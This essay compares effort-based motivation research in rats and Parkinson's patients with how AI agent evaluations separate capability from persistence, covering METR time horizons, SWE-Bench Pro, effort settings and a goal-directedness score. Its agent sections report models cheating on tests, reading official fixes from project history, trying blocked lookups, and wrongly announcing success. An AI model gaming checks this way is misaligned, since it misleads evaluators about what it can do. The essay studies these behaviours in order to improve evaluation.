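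Offering free food helps separate willingness from ability. The rat can press for pellets it likes or eat ordinary laboratory chow from the floor. If the chow is worth F, the rat should quit earlier, at about (R − F) / c. Eight rats pressed much less once chow was available, although the pellets and the lever were unchanged. Drugs that block dopamine receptors lowered the breakpoint further, but the rats ate as much chow as before or more. When the experimenters fed rats beforehand or gave them appetite suppressants, both pressing and chow intake fell. The dopamine blockers had therefore not simply made the rats less hungry.

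Fixed-ratio experiments, in which a rat must press a lever a set number of times for each food pellet, help show whether rats can still press after dopamine depletion. *The Neurobiology of Activational Aspects of Motivation* (Salamone and Correa, 2023) reports that depletion has little effect when each press earns a pellet, and progressively larger effects when a pellet requires 5, 16 or 64 presses. Feeding the rats beforehand reduces pressing more than depletion does when one press is enough, but less when 64 are required.

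More presses also take more time, so the rats might have been avoiding the delay. But dopamine depletion has little effect when the first press after a waiting period earns the food, even if the wait averages two minutes. It has a larger effect when the same wait comes with a requirement of five or ten presses. In another task, rats could press once for two pellets or up to 20 times for four. A dopamine blocker made them choose the larger reward less often, and the extra waiting time did not explain the change.

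A rat that can press a lever once may not be able to press it 64 times in quick succession. The best evidence on this point comes from a detailed record of rats given tetrabenazine, a drug that depletes dopamine. They pressed slightly more slowly within each run of presses, but the larger change was that they took many more long pauses, during which they ate chow. The total time they spent getting and eating food did not change, so they mostly moved their time from work to free food.

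### Wanting without liking

A rat might also stop working because food no longer gives it pleasure. This was once the leading explanation for the effects of dopamine loss. Choice, food intake and lever pressing cannot test this explanation, because they measure only whether an animal pursues food. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson call this pursuit "wanting" and the immediate response to the food "liking". They put the words in quotation marks because neither has to be conscious.

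To measure liking, experimenters run a sweet or bitter solution directly into a rat's mouth. Rats rhythmically stick out their tongues at sugar, and gape and shake their heads at quinine. The rat does not have to approach, choose or work for anything, so its reaction does not depend on its willingness to do so.

Berridge and Robinson destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the rest of the striatum in rats. Such rats will starve beside food unless someone feeds them, although they can still walk, chew and swallow under at least some conditions. Their reactions to sugar and quinine were normal. The brainstem might have produced these reactions as reflexes while the rest of the brain no longer valued the taste, so the researchers paired a taste with illness. The depleted rats learned to react to it with aversion, which normally requires the forebrain. Diazepam, a sedative,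 also increased liking reactions in the depleted rats, as it does in healthy rats.

Animals can also want a reward more without liking it more. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in feeding, makes rats eat avidly without increasing their liking reactions. If anything, they show more aversion. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that raises dopamine between nerve cells by 70%. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they set off sooner, paused less and resisted distractions better than normal mice, but did not show more liking for sugar. They also learned the task in fewer trials, so the runway alone does not separate their drive from their learning.

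Mice that cannot make dopamine provide a better test of learning. They barely seek food, which could mean that they never learn where it is. *Dopamine in the Brain* summarises experiments in which Robinson and colleagues gave such mice caffeine, which made them active enough to explore a T-maze. On a later day, the researchers restored dopamine with L-dopa and found that the mice had learned without dopamine where the food was, although they needed dopamine to go after it.

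Researchers who agree that animals still like rewards after losing dopamine disagree about what the loss changes. Berridge and Robinson think it reduces the pull of rewards. Salamone and colleagues think it mainly affects how animals respond to the work required to get them. *Putting desire on a budget* describes an observation that favours the second view. When food is free, changes in dopamine do not alter which food rats prefer. If dopamine loss weakened the pull of a favourite food, rats' preference for it should shrink even when no work is involved.

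The starving rats seem to contradict this, because they ignore free food. This may be because they have lost more dopamine. Near-total loss also disrupts movement, so these rats are weaker evidence for a pure loss of drive than the maze rats, which climbed when they had to.

### Effort scaled to a person's own strength

Human studies can use a similar choice between easy and hard work. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* describes one version of the Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task. Participants choose between pressing a button 30 times in seven seconds with the index finger of their dominant hand to win $1, and pressing it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand to win between $1.24 and $4.30. Before choosing, they see whether the probability of winning is 12%, 50% or 88%. People with more anhedonia, a reduced interest or pleasure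 in rewards, chose the hard option less often.

If everyone has to make the same 100 presses, a person with stiff or weak fingers faces a harder task and has a good reason to refuse. This is a particular problem in Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement. In *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease*, Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018) therefore scaled the required force to each person's maximum.

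The researchers tested 39 patients, 21 with apathy and 18 without, and 32 healthy people of similar age. Each patient came for two morning sessions, one on their normal dopamine medication and one after going without it since the previous night. They varied which session came first. At the start of each session, participants squeezed a handgrip as hard as they could three times with each hand, and the strongest squeeze counted as that hand's maximum.

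Participants then saw offers, each shown as a cartoon apple tree. The reward was 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 apples, each supposedly worth a penny. The effort required was 10, 24, 38, 52, 66 or 80% of the person's maximum force. Each of the 36 combinations appeared five times, making 180 offers. A participant who accepted had five seconds to reach the required force and hold it for one second. A participant who refused waited for the same five seconds, so refusing did not save time.

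On medication, patients with apathy accepted 15 percentage points fewer offers than healthy people and 10 points fewer than other patients. Across all patients, acceptance was 6 points lower off medication than on it, although some individuals accepted more offers without their drugs. Apathy and medication affected different offers:

| | Apathy | Being off medication |
|---|---|---|
| Offers that patients refused more often | Low reward, especially with low effort | High reward with high effort |
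| Extra force beyond the requirement | No difference | Lower by 2.5% of maximum |
| Success on accepted offers | Over 95%, no difference | Over 95%, no difference |

Medication had a similar effect in patients with and without apathy, and apathetic patients still tended to refuse small rewards when taking it. This fits the mixed results of dopamine drugs for apathy. One trial found that piribedil improved apathy after brain surgery for Parkinson's disease, while another found no significant benefit from rotigotine.

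### Is the effort too costly or the reward too weak?

Apathetic patients may mind effort more or care less about rewards. A simple effort-discounting formula shows how the pattern of refusals can help to distinguish the two:

value = reward − k × effort²

Reward is the number of apples, effort is the fraction of a person's maximum force, and k measures how much the person minds effort. If the offer is 15 apples for 80% effort, a person with k = 5 values it at 15 − 5 × 0.8² = 11.8 and accepts, while a person with k = 25 values it at 15 − 25 × 0.8² = −1 and refuses. Both would accept one apple for 10% effort, which they value at 0.95 and 0.75 respectively.

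As sensitivity to effort (k) increases, people refuse hard offers first. Someone would refuse one apple for 10% effort only if k exceeded 100, and that person would also refuse 15 apples for 80% effort. Apathetic patients tended to refuse small rewards even when they were easy to get, so greater sensitivity to effort cannot fully explain their refusals.

To represent a weaker response to reward, one can multiply the reward by a factor s. But if a person accepts every offer with a positive value, only the ratio of s to k matters, and halving s has exactly the same effect as doubling k. The two come apart if the person also needs some minimum value before bothering to act at all. With a minimum of 0.5, the results are:

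| Person | 1 apple for 10% effort | 15 apples for 80% effort |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1, k = 5 | 0.95, accepts | 11.8, accepts |
| Minds effort more (s = 1, k = 25) | 0.75, accepts | −1, refuses |
| Responds less to reward (s = 0.4, k = 5) | 0.35, refuses | 2.8, accepts |

The person who minds effort more resembles patients off medication, and the person who responds less to reward resembles patients with apathy. These numbers are illustrative. Le Heron and colleagues used a regression model rather than this formula, and concluded that apathy makes rewards less motivating.

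A higher minimum would produce much the same refusals as a weaker response to reward. If the first person in the table needed a value of 1 instead of 0.5, they would refuse the single apple but still accept the 15. So the choices alone do not show whether patients with apathy care less about rewards or find doing anything more of a bother. Le Heron and colleagues point to other evidence for the weaker response to reward, including a study in which apathetic patients' pupils widened less when a reward was on offer.

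The result also needs replication. It depends on a three-way interaction between apathy, reward and effort in 39 patients, and the simpler interaction between apathy and reward was not significant. The rewards were very small, and a person who will not squeeze for them may still make an effort for something that matters more. The experiment did not measure persistence, because each squeeze had to last only a second.

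### Slowness and fatigue

Movement problems could make patients refuse offers even when the effort is adjusted to their strength. Being off medication worsened their average score on a standard movement scale from 28.4 to 35.9, but their maximum force stayed the same. Patients whose movement worsened more did not refuse significantly more offers, so slower movement is unlikely to explain the refusals in this study.

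The researchers also took precautions against fatigue. The computer chose at random which hand had to squeeze, participants rested between blocks, and a quarter of the accepted offers turned out not to require a squeeze. Acceptance did not fall over the session, so accumulating tiredness is unlikely to explain the refusals.

The calibration still has a weakness, because a maximum voluntary squeeze depends on willingness. If patients used only 80% of their real strength during calibration, the hardest offers would require 64% of their real strength instead of 80%. This could make apathetic patients appear less sensitive to effort than they are, but it would not explain why they refused easy offers.

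Fatigue is hard to separate from drive even in principle. Béreau, Van Waes and colleagues (2023), in *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, note that fatigue and apathy often occur together, and that a reduced response to reward or a greater sensitivity to effort could contribute to both. Someone who finds every task harder will complain of fatigue and also turn down work. Similarly, Salamone and Correa suggest that dopamine loss in rats may make work seem harder, or may make a rat underestimate its capacity for work and so refuse work it could do.

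Movement and motivation also share brain circuits. Hungry rats run faster through a maze, and Salamone and Correa doubt that this is strictly an effect of either movement or motivation. One way to separate the two is to cause brain damage too small to impair movement noticeably. Béreau and colleagues describe rats that lost about 70% of the dopamine in the upper part of the striatum. The rats had no significant movement problems and still responded normally to rewards, but their motivation to work for rewards fell sharply.

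That result supports a separation between drive and movement, but it conflicts with the maze experiments on which brain region is involved. In the same series of experiments, partial damage to the dopamine cells that supply the nucleus accumbens did not reduce motivation. But Salamone and Correa report that dopamine depletion in the accumbens makes rats switch from lever pressing to free chow, while depletion in the upper striatum does not. Differences in task and lesion size may explain some of the conflict.

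### Does the behaviour depend on the goal?

An animal may work hard without working for a goal. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues used two tests to find out whether an action depends on its outcome.

Outcome devaluation changes the value of the outcome:

1. A rat learns to press one lever for one food and another lever for a different food.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenters let the rat eat its fill of one food, or pair that food with illness.
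3. The rat gets the levers back, but neither now delivers food, so it cannot learn anything new from the results of its presses.

If the rat presses less on the lever for the devalued food only, its behaviour depends on the food's current value. General weakness or slowness would not explain this result, because it would reduce pressing on both levers. If the rat presses both levers as before, it is acting out of habit.

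Contingency degradation breaks the link between the action and the food without changing the food's value. The experimenters deliver the food just as often when the rat does not press, so pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat sensitive to the link presses less, while a rat acting out of habit keeps pressing.

Some brain lesions make rats insensitive to both changes, though the rats can still learn to press a lever for food. These lesions include damage before training to the prelimbic cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe) and damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum (the upper, inner part of the striatum). Damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum keeps rats sensitive to the food's value even after training that would normally turn pressing into a habit. Berridge and Robinson note that very long training can also make an action automatic in a healthy animal.

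These tests measure something different from how hard an animal works. A dopamine-depleted rat that takes two freely available pellets works less, but its choice still depends on how much food is in each arm and how much effort it takes to get it. A high breakpoint is evidence of persistence, but showing that the persistence serves a goal requires a test such as devaluation.

### Design controls

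- Remove the obstacle, to check that the subject can still identify the larger reward and prefers it.
- Remove the easy alternative, to check that the subject can do the hard work.
- Offer the reward for free, to check that the subject still wants it.
- Scale the effort to each subject's own maximum, and check how often they succeed when they accept.
- Vary reward and effort independently, and look at which offers the subject refuses.
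- Make accepting and refusing take the same time, so that impatience does not look like unwillingness to work.
- Look for a decline over the session, which may indicate fatigue.
- Change the value of the outcome or its link with the action, and keep a second action as a comparison.

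## Do current agent evaluations make the split?

Most evaluations of AI agents use few of the controls that experimenters developed for rats and patients. They mostly count successes, and so measure performance. Some evaluators examine why runs failed, but mainly to get a better estimate of capability. None of the evaluations below scores persistence separately.

### Why a run fails

A failed run can have at least six causes:

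- Inability: the agent makes full use of what it has and still can't solve the task.
- Stopping early: the agent ends the run although it could have made more progress.
- Refusal: the agent declines to do some or all of the task.
- Misreading the goal: the agent does a different task from the one it was given.
- Exhausted budget: the harness ends the run at a limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).
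- Harness fault: a tool breaks, or the task itself contains an error.

Stopping early is the most direct sign of low goal-directedness. A refusal also counts as low goal-directedness toward the given goal, although the reason may be a competing goal such as avoiding harm. The other four causes are weak evidence of how ready the agent was to keep working.

The causes overlap. An agent that spends its whole budget repeating one faulty command ran out of tokens because it lacked skill. An agent that wrongly announces success stopped early, but only because it missed its own mistake. A refusal may come from a separate system rather than the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the two larger models, Sol and Terra, and can cut off an unsafe answer while the model is producing it. If a tester runs a cybersecurity benchmark with such classifiers active,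 a blocked answer may look like a failure of the model.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, publishes one of the best-known measures of what they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take an expert ten hours, not to how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

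The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs an agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and then fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length. A simple curve of this kind is

P = h / (h + t)

where P is the probability of success, t is the time a human expert needs and h is the time horizon. With h = 10 hours, the agent solves 80% of tasks that take an expert 2.5 hours, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks.

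Suppose this agent also abandons one run in five, whatever the task. Its success rate becomes 0.8 × h / (h + t), which falls to 50% at t = 6 hours. Its horizon has dropped from ten hours to six, though it is no less capable. This would show up on very short tasks, because it would fail a fifth of those too. But if it mostly abandoned long tasks, its curve could look just like a less capable agent's.

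Across six runs of each task that takes an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Giving up at random would produce mixed results, so it doesn't explain the consistent failures. The obvious explanation is inability, though an agent could also misread the same instruction every time.

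METR removes some causes of failure before it calculates the horizon. It first tries the agent on a small development set to choose a harness and fix spurious failures. It restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks and afterwards checks whether the agent had enough tokens. The procedure METR describes does not include a separate count of runs in which the agent gave up or refused.

METR also looks for cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs:

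| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and it warns on its time-horizon page that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even so, the model's propensity to cheat changed the estimate of its capability by a factor of more than 20. Excluding the cheating runs does not solve the problem, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. A run that ends in cheating does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. It also does not show that the model has low drive, since an agent that digs out hidden source code to find the answer may be working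 hard for a high score.

METR reports misread instructions only in its written comments. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and noted that the model occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. METR does not say how often this happened, so a reader cannot work out how much better the model would have done with clearer instructions.

For humans, by contrast, METR usually estimates a task's length from successful attempts, which excludes people who gave up. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

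The same ratio between horizons can also represent different gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This problem affects any study that changes an agent's harness to make it persist longer and reports the effect as a ratio of horizons.

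METR attributed the growth in time horizons up to early 2025 mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to a mistake takes both the skill to find another approach and the readiness to try it, and the time horizon does not separate the two.

### Coding benchmarks

Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. SWE-Bench Pro gives them problems to fix in existing software projects. Both use an automatic check of the result to decide whether the agent succeeded. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models on the two benchmarks in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at the second-highest effort level they compared and 73 at the highest.

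This kind of check can pass an agent that found the answer instead of working it out. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro includes each project's history, which can contain the official fix. At the highest effort level, GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 75.0% of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models did worse on the corrected version at their highest effort level. METR would probably have flagged many of these runs for review, but the benchmark's ordinary score counts them as successes.

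The table shows what happens to each kind of run in the two types of evaluation.

| What happened in the run | METR's time horizons | Score on a coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could not solve the task | Failure | Failure |
| The agent gave up early | Failure | Failure |
| The agent refused | Failure | Failure |
| The agent misread the goal | Failure, sometimes with a written comment | Failure |
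| The budget ran out | METR checks whether it was large enough | Failure |
| The harness or task was faulty | METR fixes the fault or restarts the run | Failure, unless the tester notices |
| The agent cheated and passed the check | Failure, after human review | Success |

A tester can recover more from the full record of a run, but only if someone reads it or has a model label it.

### Work that people have to judge

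Newer evaluations include tasks without an automatic check. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure. In one new task, models design an evaluation and METR researchers score it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The researchers found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

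The research group Epoch AI took a similar approach in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on real tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

These tests are closer to ordinary work, but their failures are harder to explain. An agent may produce a weak research design because it has poor judgement or because it settled for its first idea. When a task has an automatic check, a tester can at least see whether the agent stopped despite evidence that it had failed. On an open-ended task, the agent has to judge whether its work is good enough, and that judgement is part of the skill being tested.

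### The effort setting

Many developers now let users choose how much effort a model puts into a task, typically on a scale from "low" to "high" or "max". The setting changes how much computation the model uses without changing the model itself. It can also affect how much an agent plans and how often it uses tools.

A single score depends on an arbitrary choice of effort setting. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI therefore reports performance as a curve over effort levels, to show both what a model can do and how much effort it needs. The peak of such a curve estimates capability better than the score at a default setting. The peak isn't always at the highest effort level, as GPT-5.6 Sol's Terminal-Bench results show, and choosing the best of several noisy scores will somewhat overstate capability. The curve also doesn't show whether the agent gave up early at any level.

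Sun and colleagues studied the setting in more detail in October 2026. They tested four proprietary models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and Claude Sonnet 5) and four whose weights anyone can download (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Besides the two coding benchmarks, they used the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each model and benchmark, they varied the effort level and kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same. Models had ten attempts at each mathematics problem and four at each science question. Because of the cost, agents had only one run per coding task at each effort level.

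Models often solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's total fell from 76 to 73 at higher effort because it solved five new tasks and failed eight it had solved before. Those eight failures may be due to chance. Sun and colleagues repeated the runs on another coding benchmark and found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them.

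On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, even though these tasks did not need the extra effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The agent called the model about twice as often (28.4 times per task instead of 14.7) and used more computation within each call.

Turning reasoning off sometimes raised the cost. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at every reasoning level, it averaged 5.4 calls at low effort. With reasoning off, it averaged 21.5 calls and cost 4.58 times as much. An agent may therefore take many steps because it keeps trying after setbacks or because it thinks too little before each one, which makes the number of steps a poor measure of persistence.

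Some of the extra work at high effort was checking. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs. In Sonnet 5's own Terminal-Bench runs, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest effort level to 12.3 at the highest on tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. If higher effort mainly made the agent persist after setbacks, one would expect the larger increase on the tasks it failed.

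### Drive or a spending limit?

An effort setting could, for example, limit the tokens an agent uses or multiply them. A limit should not affect tasks that stay below it. Suppose one task needs 1,000 tokens and another needs 20,000. Raising the limit from 5,000 to 50,000 lets the agent finish the second task and doesn't change how many tokens it uses on the first. If the setting instead multiplies all work by four, the agent will use 4,000 tokens on the first task and gain nothing from the extra 3,000. Sun and colleagues conclude from token use on easy tasks that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier than a limit.

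Hu and Wang reached the opposite conclusion in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (May 2026). They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort levels on six kinds of reasoning problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about causes. In arithmetic, the models used almost the same number of tokens at low and high effort. The effort setting made more difference on problems that needed longer reasoning, but still much less than the kind of problem did. Hu and Wang interpret the setting as an upper limit, and think training mostly fixes how the models distribute work across problems.

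Their main question was whether models spend more tokens on the problems that take people longer, and they found that models do. Across the six kinds of problem, the correlation between the models' tokens and people's response times was about 0.89 at every effort level. This correlation can't show whether the effort setting acts as a limit or a multiplier, because multiplying every token count by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged. The evidence for a limit therefore comes from the token counts alone. Tests of whether effort changed the match with human times within each kind of problem were also inconclusive, with Bayes factors between 0.41 and 0.43 (values below about 0.33 would count as moderate evidence of no effect).

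The two studies have no model in common. Hu and Wang used two models from one family on short problems with a single answer, while Sun and colleagues used newer models and included long tasks with tools. Both could be right about the systems they tested, particularly because developers build the setting differently. Sun and colleagues summarise what some of them have disclosed:

- OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to follow keywords for effort in their instructions.
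- Qwen3 has a token budget, and the system interrupts the model's reasoning when it runs out.
- The training of Kimi K3 penalises runs that exceed a token budget for the problem.
- The training of Inkling includes a numerical effort value and a cost for every token.

Qwen3's setting is plainly a token limit. Inkling's comes closer to a setting for drive, because a penalty per token resembles the effort of each press for a rat at a lever. Suppose that solving a task earns 1 point, and another attempt takes 1,000 tokens and has a 20% chance of success. The attempt gains 0.2 points on average, so it is worth making at a penalty of 0.0001 points per token, which totals 0.1, but not at 0.0003, which totals 0.3. An agent that learned to act on such penalties would persist longer when the penalty was low, but it would still drop a task with little chance of success. An agent with only a token limit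 might continue with both promising and hopeless tasks until it reached the limit. A tester could therefore hold the setting constant, vary the chance of success and see when the agent stops.

Some of the behaviour at high effort looks like greater drive. In the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to look up answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at the highest level, even though the restrictions blocked these attempts. It became much more likely to try another way of getting a passing result. But higher effort also changed how it approached the task, not just how long it worked.

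The effort setting is of limited use for telling a skilled agent like A from a persistent one like B, because changing it may affect both the chance that each attempt succeeds and the number of attempts. More reasoning before each action can make an attempt more likely to succeed, and a longer run can allow more attempts.

Sun and colleagues also tested a procedure that changes the number of attempts more directly, by starting each task at the lowest effort level and trying again at the highest only if an outside check finds that the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.6% of tasks this way and cost 17.4% less than when it always used the highest level, which solved 83.0%. Some of the gain must come from having a second chance at the failed tasks. The agent did not decide to try again, so the result shows what it can do when the procedure supplies the persistence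 and detects the failure.

### The case for keeping competence in

Some safety researchers see no need for the split. A 2024 evaluation project deliberately defined goal-directedness as the ability to steer the world toward an outcome, which requires both intention and competence. The researchers argued that an incompetent agent is less dangerous whatever it intends, so evaluators concerned with harm should measure whether the agent can achieve the outcome.

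This choice lets the tester score outcomes without deciding whether a failure reflects weak intention or weak skill, which is often impossible to tell. The score also relates directly to what the agent could do today. A tester can add pressure, such as conflicting goals or misleading advice, and see whether the agent still reaches the goal. One reader objected that this sounded like an ordinary capability test and asked what it would add to benchmarks such as SWE-Bench. The researchers replied that they were also testing when models fail, how far ahead they plan and how they handle conflicting goals.

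One of their tests was a business simulation with 12 tasks, in which a model had to choose the most profitable options within a budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by exceeding the budget, while GPT-4o made fewer than one. GPT-4o did better overall but performed poorly on two tasks, one where the most profitable options were illegal and another where they went against the company's values. The researchers suspected that its safety training was the cause. A combined score lowers both models' results, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo was bad at following the simulation's rules and GPT-4o may have been unwilling to choose the most profitable options.

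The difference matters because a better harness or a more capable successor could remove the first model's weakness, while a reluctance to break the law might persist through both changes. Similarly, a combined score would not show what the small model in Shayegani and colleagues' tests might do if it became more capable. An evaluator can reasonably use the combined score to decide whether to release a particular system, but needs the two parts to predict how the next one will behave.

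### Tests of propensity

Some evaluators already report a propensity alongside success. OpenAI tests whether a model can finish a difficult task without overwriting a user's data, and separately scores how well it avoids overwriting the data. GPT-5.6 Sol matched GPT-5.5 on the combined measure but did slightly worse on avoidance alone. A tester could treat early stopping the same way, with one score for finished tasks and another for how often the agent gave up with budget left.

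*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. It cites several sources that suggest considering propensities, including the EU's code of practice for AI. The battery covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to altruism, with 8,376 test items. Each item describes a situation and offers three actions. One serves the stated objective, another expresses the propensity, and the third is wrong for an unrelated reason. The third option helps separate a tendency from a mistake, which a success rate alone cannot do.

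The battery is new and still needs validation. A language model wrote the items and assigned each one a range of propensity levels at which the first action would be the right choice. When another model estimated these ranges from the finished items, its range matched exactly for only 30.5% of them, though 83.2% were within one level at both ends.

The battery's 28 propensities do not include persistence. Conscientiousness and the need for achievement come closest, but the battery measures them through single choices in written situations. A model that picks the diligent option there may still stop halfway through a long task.

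## Can a model be scored on how much of its own capability it uses?

In April 2025, Everitt and colleagues published a score designed to measure how much of its own capability a model uses. They tested a language model on each part of a task separately, used the results to calculate how well it should do the whole task, and compared that with how well it actually did.

### The GD score

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return at the model's own capability − random return)

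The return is the reward for a task, such as the height of a tower in centimetres. The random return is the average return of an agent that acts at random. The best return at the model's own capability is the average return the model would get if it made full use of its skills.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks. (The numbers here are invented.) Random towers average 15.0 cm. The model's measured accuracy in judging heights would allow an average of 16.1 cm, but its towers average 15.8 cm. Its score is

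GD = (15.8 − 15.0) / (16.1 − 15.0) = 0.8 / 1.1 = 0.73

The model achieves 73% of the improvement over chance that its capability allows. Dividing 15.8 by 16.1 would have given 98%, which is misleading because even a random tower is fairly tall. Other results would give other scores:

| Average tower | GD | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 14.8 cm | −0.18 | Worse than choosing at random |
| 15.0 cm | 0 | No better than choosing at random |
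| 15.8 cm | 0.73 | Partial use of capability |
| 16.1 cm | 1 | Full use of capability |
| 16.2 cm | 1.09 | The estimate of capability was too low |

A model can score 1 without being good at the task. If a second model judged heights so badly that its ceiling was 15.5 cm, and its towers averaged 15.5 cm, its GD would be 1 even though it built lower towers than the first model.

### How subtask errors become a ceiling

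The tests take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks that the model moves and measures by typing commands. Each block has a random height between 5 and 10 cm. Measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the true height, so those of an 8 cm block are typically off by about 0.8 cm. The instructions state that measurements may be noisy, that repeating them helps and that there is no limit on their number.

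Everitt and colleagues built four composite tasks from five subtasks:

| Composite task | What the model has to do | Subtasks used for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide all the blocks, whose heights it knows, into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible, and state the answer | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
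| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and also build the towers | The three above, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Solve the same problem and build the towers without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant extract from Wikipedia.

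Each subtask isolates one skill. To test height estimation, the researchers ask the model for the height of one block, let it measure the block any number of times and record the error in its answer. To test listing, they keep asking for another way to divide the blocks until the model reports that it has finished. There are three ways to divide three blocks into two towers, seven for four blocks and 15 for five.

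A simulation then turns the errors into a ceiling. For Information Gathering it works like this:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs on the full task.
2. For each block, draw at random one of the errors that the model made in height estimation, and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks with the highest estimates.
4. Record their true combined height.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and average the results.

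Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 7.0 and 6.5 cm tall and the simulation draws errors of −0.2, −0.6 and +0.3. The estimates are 8.8, 6.4 and 6.8 cm, so the simulated builder chooses the first and third blocks and gets 15.5 cm, although the first and second would have given 16.0 cm. A model with larger errors makes more of these mistakes in the simulation, so its ceiling is lower.

The other tasks need more simulated steps. The simulation draws the number of arrangements that the model listed, generates that many at random, adds an evaluation error to each and picks the one that looks best. It then moves blocks between the towers to reproduce the model's errors in selecting and building.

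### What eight models did

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested two Claude models (3.7 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku), three GPT models (4o, 4 Turbo and 3.5 Turbo) and three Gemini models (2.0 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash). Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. The researchers also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies.

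Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gap was too small to be certain. Several models scored 1 on Cognitive Effort and lower on other tasks.

The shortfall often came from taking too few measurements. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when height estimation was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

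Taking fewer readings can be sensible, because a builder only needs to know which blocks are tallest. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once, then took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. But most models that measured less did not arrange the blocks optimally. The GD score depends on the resulting towers, not the number of readings.

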